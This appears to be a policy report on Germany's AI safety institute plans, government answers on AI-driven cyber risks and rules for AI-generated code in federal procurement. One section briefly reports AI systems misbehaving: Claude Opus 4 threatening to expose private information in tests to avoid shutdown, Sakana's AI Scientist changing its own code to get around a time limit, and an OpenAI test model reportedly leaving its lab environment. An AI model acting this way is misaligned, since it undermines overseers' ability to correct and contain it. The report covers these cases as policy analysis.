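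The government reportedly chose Berlin for the first phase to keep the institute close to the ministries. Pralle and colleagues find this convincing, since the institute will have to brief several ministries at short notice and may need to discuss classified material. They compare it with the foreign intelligence service, which moved its headquarters from Pullach, near Munich, to Berlin for similar reasons.

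The argument for the Saarland is partly about regional policy, because Germany traditionally spreads its federal institutions across the country and the state wants to become a technology centre. Saarbrücken also has research strengths that would help with recruitment. The seat for the second phase appears to be undecided, and the Saarland intends to try again.

### Staff and money

| | UK AISI | DE-AISI, autumn 2026 | Bitkom's proposal for DE-AISI |
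|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 2023 | Decision in June 2026 | As soon as possible |
| **Organisation** | Part of the science and technology ministry | Virtual nucleus at the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur | State-owned GmbH linked to BMDS |
| **Staff** | More than 250 | No concrete long-term plan | International experts, starting with the technical director |
| **Funding** | £66 million a year (about €76 million) | No concrete long-term plan | At least €100 million for the first two years, then at least €75 million a year |
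| **Pay** | Better than the rest of the civil service | No special arrangement announced | Exemption from the federal pay limit |

The government decided to found DE-AISI when the 2026 budget was already in force, so the work in 2026 probably depends on staff and money that the two authorities and their ministries already had. This makes the cost hard to identify, since a BSI employee who tests AI models for the nucleus may appear in the budget only as a BSI employee.

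For 2027, the parliamentary budget committee approved €1.52 billion for BMDS, according to the Bundestag's *Haushalt 2027* (2026). This is €72.04 million more than the government had proposed. It is unclear how much of the total, if any, is for DE-AISI. The increase is close to the annual sum Bitkom wants for the institute, but this is probably a coincidence, because only three weeks earlier the government had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term funding. The interior ministry may also contribute, because it is responsible for the BSI.

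Most German proposals would give the institute €60 million to €75 million or more a year, roughly what the UK AISI receives. Bitkom proposes a starting budget that averages €50 million a year, about a third less than the UK AISI's. At €75 million, the institute would cost the equivalent of about 5% of the digital ministry's 2027 budget. A federal ministry can afford that, but it is a large commitment to an institute whose legal form is still undecided.

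Money alone would not quickly close the gap with the UK institute, which has three years' more experience and priority access to state computing resources. The UK institute has also published research at leading AI conferences and in the journal *Science*. Bitkom believes developers share unreleased models with the institute because of this research record, since they benefit from its expertise. Pralle and colleagues are more cautious and note recent reports that even the UK AISI may struggle to get such access.

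DE-AISI will need secure, powerful computers to test models, and BMDS could in principle use the cloud contract to order some computing time for it from T-Systems or SVA. The ministry has given no sign that it plans to do this.

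## October 2026: the answer on the risks of powerful AI models

The answer on powerful AI models is almost certainly the government's reply to the AfD's inquiry about Mythos (21/8325). The Bundestag's news service reported three AfD inquiries about AI in October 2026 and three government answers on 27 October, and each answer matches a different one of the inquiries in subject.

According to Hesse, the answer on model risks contains the BSI's view of the threat and a list of measures, nearly all of it about cyberattacks. Hesse mentions no other dangers of language models, such as mass manipulation or help with building weapons.

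### Less time to install updates

The BSI's main warning is that attackers will exploit known vulnerabilities sooner. One reason is that when a software maker fixes a flaw, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program, find the lines that changed and work out how to attack machines that still run the old one. This used to take skilled people days or weeks. An AI model that reads code well can shorten the work considerably, but operators still have to test the update, schedule a restart and install it.

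The BSI tracks this race by measuring the time to exploit, the time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and actual attacks on it. According to the BSI's latest annual report, as cited in the email provider mailbox's *KI und Cybersecurity* (2026), the average was 53 days in the year to June 2025 and 25 days in the year to June 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, it was eight days.

If an authority installs updates once a month, a vulnerability disclosed on a random day stays open for up to 30 days. If attackers need 53 days to exploit it, the update always arrives in time. If they need eight, it arrives too late for about 22 in 30 vulnerabilities, or 73%. The time attackers need varies widely around the average, and they do not attack every authority, so the actual share of successful attacks would be far lower, but monthly updates are still too slow.

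The average for the latest quarter may be too low, because the BSI's way of counting may leave out vulnerabilities that attackers will first exploit months later. The fall from 53 to 25 days between two full years is better evidence.

Hesse's summary describes the faster attacks as a future development, but according to the BSI's figures they had begun by June 2026. The BSI published its report on 19 November, about three weeks after the Bundestag reported the answer. The BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026) rates the situation as "tense to critical", up from "tense" in the previous assessment.

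Attackers can also exploit flaws before an update exists. According to mailbox, researchers used AI models in autumn 2026 to find two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. The flaws were more than ten years old and let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. Technical details leaked before the official update on 21 October, and thousands of attempted attacks followed within hours. Many operators, including municipalities and hospitals, took their web servers offline as a precaution. Even an authority that always installed updates immediately would have had nothing to install at first. The BSI expects that attackers will in future rely mainly on flaws that have no update yet.

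Digital minister Wildberger sees AI as the most effective protection against AI-assisted attacks, according to ntv's *Digitalminister Wildberger will KI für Cybersicherheit einsetzen* (2026), published two days before the Bundestag's report. His argument is most convincing for software makers, who can search their own code and fix flaws before anyone else finds them. An authority that buys its software usually has to wait for the maker's update, however good its AI tools are. AI could still help it find affected machines and test the update faster.

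### An exchange with Anthropic, but no tests

The BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos, but by October it had not tested the model itself. Anthropic decides what to share, such as which flaws Mythos found and how often it succeeded. The BSI can ask questions, but it has to take the results largely on trust. In its own test, the BSI could hide ten flaws in software that German authorities use and count how many the model finds. It would then learn something about the danger to German systems that Anthropic may never have examined.

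One possible reason for the lack of tests is that the BSI did not have access to the models. In June 2026 the US government decided to block access to Anthropic's models that are good at finding vulnerabilities. When asked about this, the German interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said that a country should be able to help shape new technology. Otherwise, he said, "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims" (dpa, *Minister*, 2026). It is unclear whether the block still applied to the BSI in October. If it did not, the BSI may have lacked the staff to run tests or left the work to DE-AISI.

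None of these explanations is very reassuring. Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security* describes the BSI as the main body for such work before DE-AISI, yet the BSI had not examined the model that started the German debate.

The BSI examined the July incident involving OpenAI's test model and Hugging Face, but Hesse gives no findings. On 3 August, the BSI and the domestic intelligence service had already warned of growing dangers in cyberspace but also saw opportunities in AI, according to ntv's *Sicherheitsbehörden warnen vor Bedrohung durch mächtige KI-Systeme* (2026). The two companies presumably hold the records of what the model did, so the depth of the BSI's examination probably depended on what they were willing to share.

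On 22 October, the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, criticised the leading AI providers for a lax approach to cybersecurity, as dpa-AFX's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* (2026) reports. The BSI needs these companies' cooperation if it wants to see their models early.

### Standards, monitoring and no overall risk report

The government wants common safety standards and reliable test methods. Without them, two institutes can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. If a model breaks into a test system in 5% of its attempts, an institute that allows one attempt will most likely see it fail. If another institute allows 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The second test is more realistic, since an attacker can usually try again. A standard would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools available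 to the model and the time limit before governments could compare their results.

The list of measures also includes security checks and continuous monitoring of IT systems. Monitoring can reveal an attack early, but it does not fix the vulnerability. To do that, an authority needs to know which software runs on which machine, learn of new flaws, decide which are urgent, install the updates and check that they worked. According to mailbox's account of the BSI report, about 160 new vulnerabilities become known every day, so an authority without an up-to-date list of its software can hardly tell which ones affect it. The report also says that 92% of about 33,000 openly accessible Exchange email servers ran outdated versions at the end of October 2025, though these were not necessarily government servers.

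The Greens, who are in opposition, dispute that the government is doing enough. Their parliamentary group complains in GRÜN DIGITAL's *BSI-Bericht mahnt* (2026) that "vulnerability management" still does not exist. In German politics, this term can mean the routine described above, but also rules on whether security agencies must report flaws they discover or may keep them secret for surveillance. If the Greens mean the second, their complaint does not contradict the government's statement about monitoring. It would still be relevant to Mythos, because a flaw that an agency keeps secret is more dangerous when other people's AI models can find it quickly.

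The AfD followed up on the first meaning with inquiry 21/9468, on vulnerability management and security checks in the federal administration. The Bundestag's *Schwachstellenmanagement in der Bundesverwaltung* (2026), dated 1 December, covers the inquiry.

The government does not plan a separate report on the overall risk of generative AI. It refers instead to its continuous observation and to existing European rules. There is a reasonable case for this, since an annual report on such a fast-moving subject could be out of date on publication. The time to exploit fell from an average of 25 days over the year to eight in the last quarter. The BSI's *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026), for example, covers the year up to 30 June 2026 and so ends just before the July incident.

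But what ministries observe internally does not inform parliament or the public, and the BSI's report covers IT security, not manipulation or biological weapons. Without a single report on all these risks, members of the Bundestag have to ask about them in separate inquiries.

### The computing platform as a response

Hesse follows the BSI's warning about faster attacks with the word "therefore" and a list of measures that includes the €250 million. This implies that the government is offering a computing platform as a response to cyberattacks. But the connection could be Hesse's own, since an article that condenses many replies can easily bring together points that were further apart in the original.

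A shared platform can help with the problem the BSI describes. If 20 authorities each run their own AI servers, 20 teams have to install an urgent update. On a shared platform, the supplier can update the underlying system once for all of them, but one missed update then exposes all 20. Most of what attackers target, such as email servers, websites and older specialist programs, doesn't run on the platform.

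It is a much weaker response to dangerous models. Suppose an authority runs a language model on the platform, and an employee with a valid login asks the model for help with an attack. The platform checks the login, encrypts the data and records the request. It does not show beforehand whether the model would help, which is what an evaluation is for. The platform also has no effect on an attacker abroad who uses another model on other servers.

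Its processors could in principle run evaluations, but only of models whose files the state has. Developers of closed models such as Mythos normally keep those files to themselves and let customers use the model over the internet. More computing power in German data centres would therefore not have allowed the BSI to test Mythos, because the BSI needed permission from Anthropic and, at least in June, from the US government.

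The American block suggests a better reason to include the platform in the answer. An authority that relies on a US company's service could lose it overnight if the US government intervened. The authority could keep working if it held the model's files and ran them on a German supplier's servers. This is a real risk of powerful AI, but it comes from dependence on the supplier and would exist even if every model were harmless.

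### What changed since July 2025

Fifteen months earlier, the government had answered 30 questions from Jünger and other AfD members about AI systems that act on their own. The members began with two cases. In Anthropic's tests, its model Claude Opus 4 had threatened to publish a fictional employee's private information to avoid being shut down, and the members said such behaviour occurred in 84% of scenarios. In the other case, AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, had changed its own code during an experiment to get around a time limit.

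The government replied that it had no further information on the Claude tests. It said it drew on various sources about general-purpose models, including the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of published research. On most other points it referred to the AI Act. The members asked about a ban on models that change their own code and a moratorium on developing such systems. The government answered these and two other questions together, saying it planned no national rules for AI models alongside the European ones.

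| Subject | July 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with developers | No further information on the Claude Opus 4 tests | BSI in exchange with Anthropic about Mythos, without tests of its own |
| Body to examine AI | Reference to future market surveillance authorities | Expansion of DE-AISI |
| Rules for AI models | AI Act, no national rules planned | Reference to existing European rules |
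| Safety research | About €9.4 million in 2023 and €7.9 million in 2024, with later budgets still open | More research needed, no sum in Hesse's account |
| Role of the BSI | New powers under consideration | Threat assessment and examination of the July incident |

The biggest change concerns evaluation. In 2025 the members asked whether the government would set up a central body to monitor AI systems that can modify themselves, and the government pointed to a law it was still drafting. Eleven months later, it decided to found DE-AISI. The institute has no powers over companies, so it is not the supervisory body the AfD had in mind, but the government no longer relies only on outside reports to learn what a model can do.

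The government's position on regulation has hardly changed, and in both answers it leaves the rules for models to the EU. At the time of the July 2025 answer, the AI Act's requirements for developers of general-purpose models were still about two weeks from taking effect. The government also already supported common standards in 2025, when it described its work on international principles, most of them voluntary, and noted that no binding global regulation of AI existed.

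Government funding for interdisciplinary projects on safe and ethically responsible AI fell by 16% from 2023 to 2024, according to figures from 2025. If the state used the cloud contract up to its exact ceiling of €249.6 million over four years, it would spend an average of about €62 million a year, roughly eight times the 2024 research funding. The comparison is a little unfair because the government also gave €50 million a year to five university centres for AI, which do some safety research. Still, funding specifically for research on safe AI was small, and the government's statement in October that more research is needed does not increase it.

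In 2025, the members asked whether the government planned compulsory "sandboxing" for experimental AI systems, which means running them in a closed environment that they can't leave. The government replied that the AI Act covers the creation of *Reallabore*, or regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under an authority's supervision. These schemes do not necessarily confine the systems to a closed environment, so the reply did not properly answer the question. The question became more pressing a year later, when OpenAI's test model reportedly left its laboratory environment. A German rule would probably not have prevented this at a US company.

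### Why it is hard to prove that attackers used AI

On 2 November the Bundestag reported another AfD inquiry, about AI models and services that attackers use against federal bodies or that sellers offer specifically for such attacks. On 18 November it reported what was apparently the government's answer to this inquiry. The government could not prove any direct use of generative AI but assumed that attackers already use it for support.

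Investigators mainly see what reaches the victim. Suppose an official opens a fraudulent email and enters a password on a fake website, and the attacker copies some files. Investigators can recover the email, the login times, the network addresses and perhaps a program the attacker left behind. An AI model could have written the email, the program, both or neither. Clumsy German used to be a sign of a foreign attacker, but a model can now write a faultless message for someone who speaks no German.

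Speed doesn't prove that AI was involved either, because hundreds of attempts per minute may come from an AI agent or from the simple scripts attackers have used for decades. Investigators may notice typical features of AI-generated code, such as very regular comments, but programmers can remove these features or write that way themselves.

The best evidence is usually the instructions that the attacker gave to the model, which are on the attacker's own computer or the AI provider's servers. A provider can sometimes recognise misuse, but it then has to connect an account to a particular incident and tell the authorities. If the attacker runs a freely available model on private hardware, no provider has a record. However, when malicious software contacts a language model while running, investigators can find the request in the program.

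The word "direct" also narrows the government's statement. An attacker who asks a chatbot to summarise a ministry's organisation chart and then writes the email by hand has used AI only in preparation. The government's assumption covers such support, but few investigations would uncover it.

The BSI goes further than the government on the general trend. According to mailbox, it sees AI agents as the main cause of the worsening situation. Attacks overall rose 9% in a year, while attacks that exploit vulnerabilities rose 48% and automated searches for vulnerable systems rose 57%. This pattern fits what AI agents are good at, and it can appear in national statistics even if nobody can trace any individual attack to a model.

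The evidence is not conclusive. The number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities rose by about a third over the same period, and the BSI cites a forecast that the number of networked devices in Germany will grow by about a fifth in 2026. Both would give attackers more opportunities even without AI. The BSI's judgement is plausible, particularly because the time to exploit has fallen so quickly, but the government could support it much better with data from AI providers on the misuse they detect.

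## October 2026: the answer on AI-generated code

*Vibe-Coding im Amt*, a blog post by the journalist Krempl (2026) from the evening of 27 October, gives the most detailed account of the second answer. According to Krempl, the AfD asked the questions and BMDS led the reply, so the second answer is almost certainly the reply to the vibe-coding inquiry (21/8324) that the Bundestag had reported on 12 October.

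According to Krempl, the government described the current purchasing terms, which do not require disclosure. It neither rejected a proposal for such a requirement nor announced plans to revise the terms.

### What counts as vibe coding

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" in February 2025 for a way of programming throwaway weekend projects in which the user doesn't read the model's code and just pastes error messages back until the program runs. Many people now use the term for almost any programming with AI.

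One developer may read each line an AI assistant completes before moving on. Another may ask an AI agent for a login page, receive 600 lines and check only that the page opens. Both have delivered AI-generated code, but only the second was vibe coding in Karpathy's sense.

The AfD's concern that vulnerabilities could slip into federal software unnoticed is mainly about unchecked code. The government's reply seems to use the term more broadly, for giving instructions in everyday language instead of writing code by hand. The government is therefore not endorsing unread code when it praises the practice, especially since the reply also describes tests and reviews.

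### The finished product and the tool

The government expects AI to improve quality and speed up development noticeably. Krempl reports that BMDS considers the quality of the finished software decisive, whatever tool the developers used. The BSI's security requirements apply regardless of how the code was written.

This position is reasonable once someone has found a flaw. If a web form lets an attacker read the database, the damage is the same whether a programmer or a model wrote the faulty line. The position is less convincing as advice on finding flaws, because reviewers rarely have time to read everything with equal care and might want to know which parts are AI-generated.

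The government considers the risks manageable if developers pay attention to security throughout, specialists try to break into the system before it goes into use, and a security operations centre monitors it permanently. It also says it has control structures for AI within the administration and is expanding them.

The government knows of no case in which a security hole in federal software demonstrably came from AI-generated code. This is weak evidence that the code is safe. Contractors do not have to say which parts are AI-generated, so an authority that finds a hole will often be unable to trace it to AI. The word "demonstrably" also excludes cases where AI was only the likely cause.

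### A gap in the terms or a decision?

Krempl's headline also uses Hesse's word "forgoes". But in the text, Krempl describes the government as conceding that the duty is missing, which hardly suggests that the ministry was defending a deliberate choice.

Still, the ministry's view that the tool does not matter is an argument against a duty, even if nobody presented it as one, and it gives the ministry little reason to propose new terms. A duty could come from elsewhere, such as a vote in parliament, a change in EU law or an authority that writes one into its own contracts.

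The standard contract forms already leave room for additional agreements, so a ministry can ask a supplier to identify AI-generated code in any individual purchase. It would need to announce the requirement in the tender so that all bidders could allow for the cost. Because there is no standard duty, a supplier doesn't have to disclose anything special about AI unless the buyer asks.

### How the EVB-IT work

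EVB-IT stands for *Ergänzende Vertragsbedingungen für die Beschaffung von IT-Leistungen*, or supplementary contract terms for buying IT services. Representatives of the federal government, the states and the municipalities draft the terms and negotiate them with Bitkom. Federal budget rules generally require federal authorities to use them. As a result, authorities don't each have to write their own contract, and suppliers know roughly what to expect.

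The public sector would normally have to negotiate a general disclosure duty with Bitkom, the association of the companies that would have to fulfil it. It could probably impose a clause without Bitkom's agreement, but it has usually preferred terms that the industry accepts.

There are about a dozen contract types, and AI-generated code can enter through most of them.

| Contract type | Typical purchase | Where AI-generated code could come in |
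|---|---|---|
| *Überlassung* Type A | Permanent licence for standard software | The finished product, which the maker sells to many customers |
| *Überlassung* Type B | Standard software for a limited period | The finished product |
| *Pflege S* | Maintenance of standard software | Every update |
| *Dienstleistung* | Working time of outside specialists | Their daily programming |
| *Erstellung* | Custom software, or changes to existing software | Code that the supplier writes for the authority |
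| *System* | A complete system of hardware and software | Any of the programs in it |
| *Cloud* | Software or computing power over the internet | Code on the supplier's servers, which the authority may never receive |

Much of the state's software is bought as a product, although public discussion of AI-generated code tends to assume an *Erstellung* contract, in which a company writes a program for one authority. *Zum Einkauf von IT-Gütern im Bereich des Bundes* (2026), the Bundesregierung's April answer to the AfD, reports that the federal administration spent about €602.5 million on software products in 2025. Annual licences and maintenance accounted for €487.5 million of this, or 81%.

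A disclosure duty limited to new custom programs would miss most of these products. A single declaration on delivery would also soon be out of date for maintained software, since each update can add AI-generated code. If the duty covered updates, suppliers would have to do much more, and a large software company with customers all over the world might refuse to keep such records for one of them.

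The terms already contain several duties that apply to AI-generated code without mentioning it. The details vary by contract type, and the parties can change many of them, but for custom software the duties normally work as follows.

The supplier must deliver a program that does what the contract describes. If the program doesn't, the supplier has to fix it, and the authority may be able to reduce the price, withdraw from the contract or claim damages. The supplier must also check the software for malicious code and keep it free of hidden functions that would endanger the authority's data. A security hole can count as a defect even if the contract doesn't mention it, because software for an authority has to be fit for its purpose.

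The supplier is also responsible if the code infringes other people's rights. A model can occasionally reproduce a passage from its training data almost word for word, and that passage may be under copyright or a licence with strict conditions. If the owner takes action against the authority, the supplier has to obtain the right to use the passage, replace it or take the software back, and normally has to cover the authority's costs.

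Custom software usually comes with documentation and source code, the human-readable version of the program. These help the authority more than a statement that "AI was used", because its specialists can read the code, test it and give it to another company to develop further. But the code alone does not show who or what wrote it. For standard software, the authority often receives no source code.

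Open-source software lets outsiders inspect the code too. Under the E-Government Act, federal authorities give priority to open source when they develop or commission software, although they may still buy closed products. The German government reported in April that, on average, 13% of the software in the federal administration is open source.

A disclosure duty might not inform the public either. In the same April answer, the government refused to tell parliament which software products federal authorities use, even in classified form, because a complete list would help attackers. It would probably keep a list of AI-generated program parts secret too, shared only between supplier and buyer.

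### Extra clauses and checks at ITZBund

Neither Krempl nor Hesse describes ITZBund's additional clauses for sensitive development. The clauses might restrict the use of outside AI services or require contractors to declare it, in which case a disclosure duty would already exist for some of the most sensitive federal software. They could equally cover only security clearance and document handling.

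ITZBund uses automated tools to scan the source code for viruses and known vulnerabilities, including those in the CVE list, an international catalogue that gives each published vulnerability its own number. It then tests whether the program works as intended, and specialists regularly review code.

These checks catch different problems. A scanner is good at finding an outdated component with a known security flaw, but much worse at detecting that a new program lets one clerk open another department's files, because only someone who knows the office's rules can see that this is wrong. Function tests may also miss it if they only confirm that authorised clerks can open their own files. Much therefore depends on the reviews, and the government apparently gave no figure for how much code reviewers read.

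The government says stricter rules apply to sensitive and classified information. Developers may process such data with AI only on the state's own computers, using language models in ITZBund's data centres that have no internet connection. This is meant to protect the prompt, the text a developer gives the model. A developer looking for a bug might paste in part of a secret program or a real case file, and using an outside service would send that text to another company's servers.

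The arrangement protects secrets but doesn't make the code correct. A model can suggest faulty code just as easily without internet access as with it. The protection also covers only work done on ITZBund's systems, so the state has to rely on contract clauses for contractors who develop on their own computers.

Staff must have training before they use AI coding assistants. The government cites Article 4 of the AI Act, whose 2024 version requires organisations that use AI to make sure, as far as they can, that their staff know enough about it. The federal IT providers are to arrange any further training themselves.

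Some of the existing courses are quite general. An annex to the government's July answer to Lemke and colleagues describes the economics ministry's "AI driving licence", an online course that staff must pass before they use KIPITZ. It takes two hours and has five modules, each followed by a test, covering data protection and ethical questions, among other things. This is probably enough for summarising a letter. A programmer also needs to recognise unsafe code that looks plausible, which two hours of general instruction will not teach.

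### Why the labelling rules hardly reach code

In 2025, the interior ministry published guidelines for the federal administration's own use of AI. Under principle A 4, users check AI-generated content for accuracy before they use it. Under principle A 5, content that people have reviewed for substance, wording and quality usually needs no label.

When Lemke and other members of Die Linke asked about AI in the digital minister's speeches in July 2026, the government argued that people remain responsible for the content and that AI is a supporting tool. Its October answer on code uses much the same reasoning.

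If authorities applied principle A 5 to software, a function that a model drafted and a programmer properly reviewed would need no label. Code that nobody had read would need one, although it is hard to see why an authority would label such code instead of reviewing it. However, the guidelines are recommendations for the administration's own staff and do not bind software companies. They also cover how authorities organise their use of AI, and BMDS advises them to involve staff representatives early.

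Individual authorities can be stricter. According to the annex to the July answer, the main points of the finance ministry's internal instructions on AI include labelling duties, the exclusion of sensitive data and the personal responsibility of staff.

Article 50 of the AI Act contains the EU's main transparency rules for AI content, and most of them have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market by then got more time to mark their output, apparently until 2 December 2026. The article imposes several duties, none of which fits a software supplier well.

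People who deal directly with an AI system must be able to know that it is AI, unless this is obvious. In slides for a July webinar, the Austrian broadcasting and telecoms regulator RTR (2026) gives code generation for developers as an example of an obvious case. A programmer who opens a coding assistant knows it is AI. Even if the duty applied, it would protect only the programmer, and the ministry that later buys the program would learn nothing from it.

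Article 50 also requires providers of generative AI to mark artificial audio, images, video and text in machine-readable form. Program code is literally text, but the article does not mention it, so it is unclear whether the rule applies. The rule is mainly meant to protect the public from deception, which suggests that it does not cover ordinary source code.

OpenAI's plans show how close the rule can come to code. According to a short item on Hesse's site from 6 October, the company will add an invisible watermark, Textgrain, to suitable texts from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in the EU. Text watermarks typically work by slightly favouring some words over equally good alternatives, creating a pattern that software can detect. Code offers fewer such choices because one wrong symbol can stop the program, and a developer who renames variables and rewrites comments may remove much of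 the pattern. For these reasons, "suitable" texts may well exclude code.

Even if the rule covered code, it would bind the AI company, not the contractor that uses its model. The ministry might be able to detect a mark in the files with the right software, but it could not use the rule to demand a list of AI-generated parts from its supplier.

Another duty applies to AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The government invoked this exception for ministerial speeches. The source code of a case-management program is not such text, so the duty does not apply to it, whether or not anyone has reviewed it.

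### The BSI's advice of 2024

In October 2024, the BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, published joint recommendations on AI coding assistants. The agencies saw benefits in drafting code, explaining unfamiliar programs, writing tests and translating old code into newer languages. They also warned that developers could reveal confidential information in their prompts, trust faulty suggestions and incorporate malicious code.

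One risk specific to language models is that a model may recommend a nonexistent software package because its name sounds plausible. An attacker who notices that models often invent the same name can publish a malicious package under that name and wait for developers to install it.

The two agencies advised organisations to analyse the risks before introducing an assistant, and developers to check and understand the code it produced. They also wanted quality assurance to increase with developers' output. For example, if AI doubles a team's output from 10,000 to 20,000 lines a month but its reviewers can still read only 10,000, half of the new code goes unread. The agencies did not ask for the code to be labelled.

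The advice dates from when assistants mostly completed lines and answered questions. Agents can now write and change whole programs with little supervision, so the point about reviewers is more pressing. The October answer, as Krempl reports it, includes regular code reviews but no commitment to expand them as AI speeds up development.

### A worked purchase

Suppose a ministry orders a €2 million program to manage grant applications. The finished program has 100,000 lines of code, and an AI model drafted half of them. The ministry uses the EVB-IT contract for custom software and adds no clause on AI.

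In the tender, the ministry describes what the program must do and how secure it must be. A bidder must answer the ministry's questions truthfully but doesn't have to volunteer that it plans to use a coding assistant. German law requires a party to reveal facts that are obviously decisive for the other side, but the use of an everyday tool will rarely be such a fact. If the ministry asks about AI and the bidder lies, the ministry can exclude the bid. If the ministry discovers the lie after awarding the contract, it may be able to contest the contract and claim damages.

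In the contract, the contractor promises a working program and can largely choose how to write it, but copyright can make the method matter. German law protects a program only if it is a person's own intellectual creation, so the 50,000 lines from the model may have no protection unless people shaped them substantially. If the ministry has insisted on exclusive rights, the contractor may be unable to grant them for that half of the program and should say so before signing. If the ministry only needs to use and change the program, the problem is much smaller, because nobody can forbid it to use unprotected code.

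During development, the contractor has to keep the ministry's information confidential. Suppose a programmer gives 200 real applications to an outside AI service to create realistic test cases. The service would then process personal data on the ministry's behalf, and EU data protection law requires the contractor to get the ministry's authorisation first. The contractor would therefore have to disclose the AI provider because of the personal data, not because of the code. It would not have to disclose the provider if the applications were invented. If the contractor passes on real applications without permission, it breaches its contract, and the ministry may also have to answer to the data protection authority.

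At acceptance, the contractor hands over the program, its documentation and the source code. It does not have to mark the 50,000 lines. The ministry tests the program and can have specialists read the code. Until acceptance, the contractor must show that the program is free of defects, and afterwards the ministry must prove that a defect exists. If the ministry knowingly accepts a defective program without reserving its rights, it can lose some of its claims.

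Fourteen months later, an applicant changes a number in the web address and sees another applicant's file. The program checks that users have logged in but not whether the file belongs to them. The model drafted this part, and nobody noticed the missing check.

The contractor must repair the program at its own expense, because the defect already existed at acceptance and the period for such claims is usually two years. It can't escape liability by blaming the model, since it chose the tool and delivered the result. It may try to recover money from the AI company, but AI companies' terms of use normally make this difficult. The affected applicants can claim compensation from the ministry, which can then seek reimbursement from the contractor.

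If the damage is €3 million and the contract limits liability for slight negligence to the contract's value of €2 million, the contractor pays at most that amount and the ministry bears at least €1 million. The limit does not apply to gross negligence. The contractor's liability could therefore depend on whether a programmer reviewed the code and overlooked the missing check, or nobody at the company read that part of the code. Records of what the model drafted and who reviewed it would help to settle this. Under the current terms, the contractor has no special duty to hand over such records when it delivers the program, and it may never have kept them.

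If the same hole had been discovered after 30 months, the ministry's claims would normally have expired, unless the contractor had known about the defect and concealed it. A separate maintenance contract might still cover the repair.

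## Whether disclosure would make government software safer

BMDS argues that the quality of the finished software matters, whatever tool the developers used. A disclosure duty could still make software safer if AI-generated code had more or different flaws than human-written code, and if knowing which code is AI-generated helped someone find them. There is fairly good evidence for the first condition and much less for the second.

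### Early assistants

In 2021, researchers tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completed code as programmers typed, on tasks where dangerous mistakes are easy to make. About 40% of the programs had exploitable vulnerabilities, according to the summary in *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026). In another early experiment, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

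The 40% is a poor guide to current tools, because those assistants suggested short passages of code and couldn't run or test them. It was also measured on tasks chosen to be risky. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, collected 7,703 files from the code-hosting platform GitHub that developers had credited to AI tools, mostly ChatGPT. An automatic scanner found no known type of weakness in 87.9% of them. A rate of flaws well below 40% is unsurprising here, because most code in an ordinary project does nothing dangerous and scanners miss some flaws.

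### Working code with known holes

Coding agents read a project's files, write a whole feature, run it and correct their own errors. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested them on 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task involved a feature that a programmer had originally written with a vulnerability, which was later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that did not mention the vulnerability. They then ran separate tests to check that the new version worked and that it did not have the original vulnerability.

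The agent with the most working solutions used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. It completed 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions both worked and were secure, so almost four in five of the working ones had a security flaw. In one task, the agent wrote a password check for the web framework Django that gave correct answers, but some faster than others. An attacker could measure the difference and learn which usernames exist, while an official trying out the login page would not notice it.

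The study has no real human baseline, because the researchers chose tasks that human programmers had got wrong at the first attempt. The result shows that agents repeat many mistakes people have made, but not that they make more mistakes than people do. The models tested date from 2025 and are well behind those in use in December 2026.

### Comparisons with human code

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched real projects for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". They compared the code marked this way with code of similar length from the same project, written before the first known use of AI there. The differences were small, which Mao and colleagues take as a sign that developers use AI carefully for real work. But the sample may make AI-generated code look better than it is, because programmers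 who credit ChatGPT are probably more careful than those who paste in its code without saying so.

The largest direct comparison appeared in September 2026. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) from open-source projects and asked three AI models to write their own version of each from its description. They then used a scanner to search the human and AI versions for insecure patterns.

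| Language | Human functions with a security finding | AI functions with a security finding |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 5.7% to 8.0% |
| Java | 3.0% | 6.1% to 19.6% |
| C | 8.9% | 6.7% to 9.4% |

The models did clearly worse than people in Java, where their code often wrote sensitive information to log files. In C, the human code had more of the most serious findings, with 13,565 against 5,941 to 11,491 for the models. C programmers have to manage memory themselves, and the human code contained many more buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory.

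The AI functions were only about half as long, probably because the models left out error handling and unusual cases. Dividing all the findings in C by average function length gives roughly 8 findings per 1,000 lines for people and 11 to 25 for the models. So whether AI code in C looks safer depends partly on whether one counts findings per function or per line.

The models in this comparison are old or small. For Python and Java, for example, the OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 Turbo. Improta and colleagues also tried the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 especially error-prone tasks, and the scanner still flagged possible security flaws in about a third. These flaws are unconfirmed, because the scanner looks for patterns in the code and does not attack the program.

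### The agents of autumn 2026

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. For each one, they set three tasks of increasing size: fill in a function, write a whole file, or rebuild a large part of the project. None of the 450 task descriptions mentioned security. The researchers then attacked the running program to see whether the vulnerability was back.

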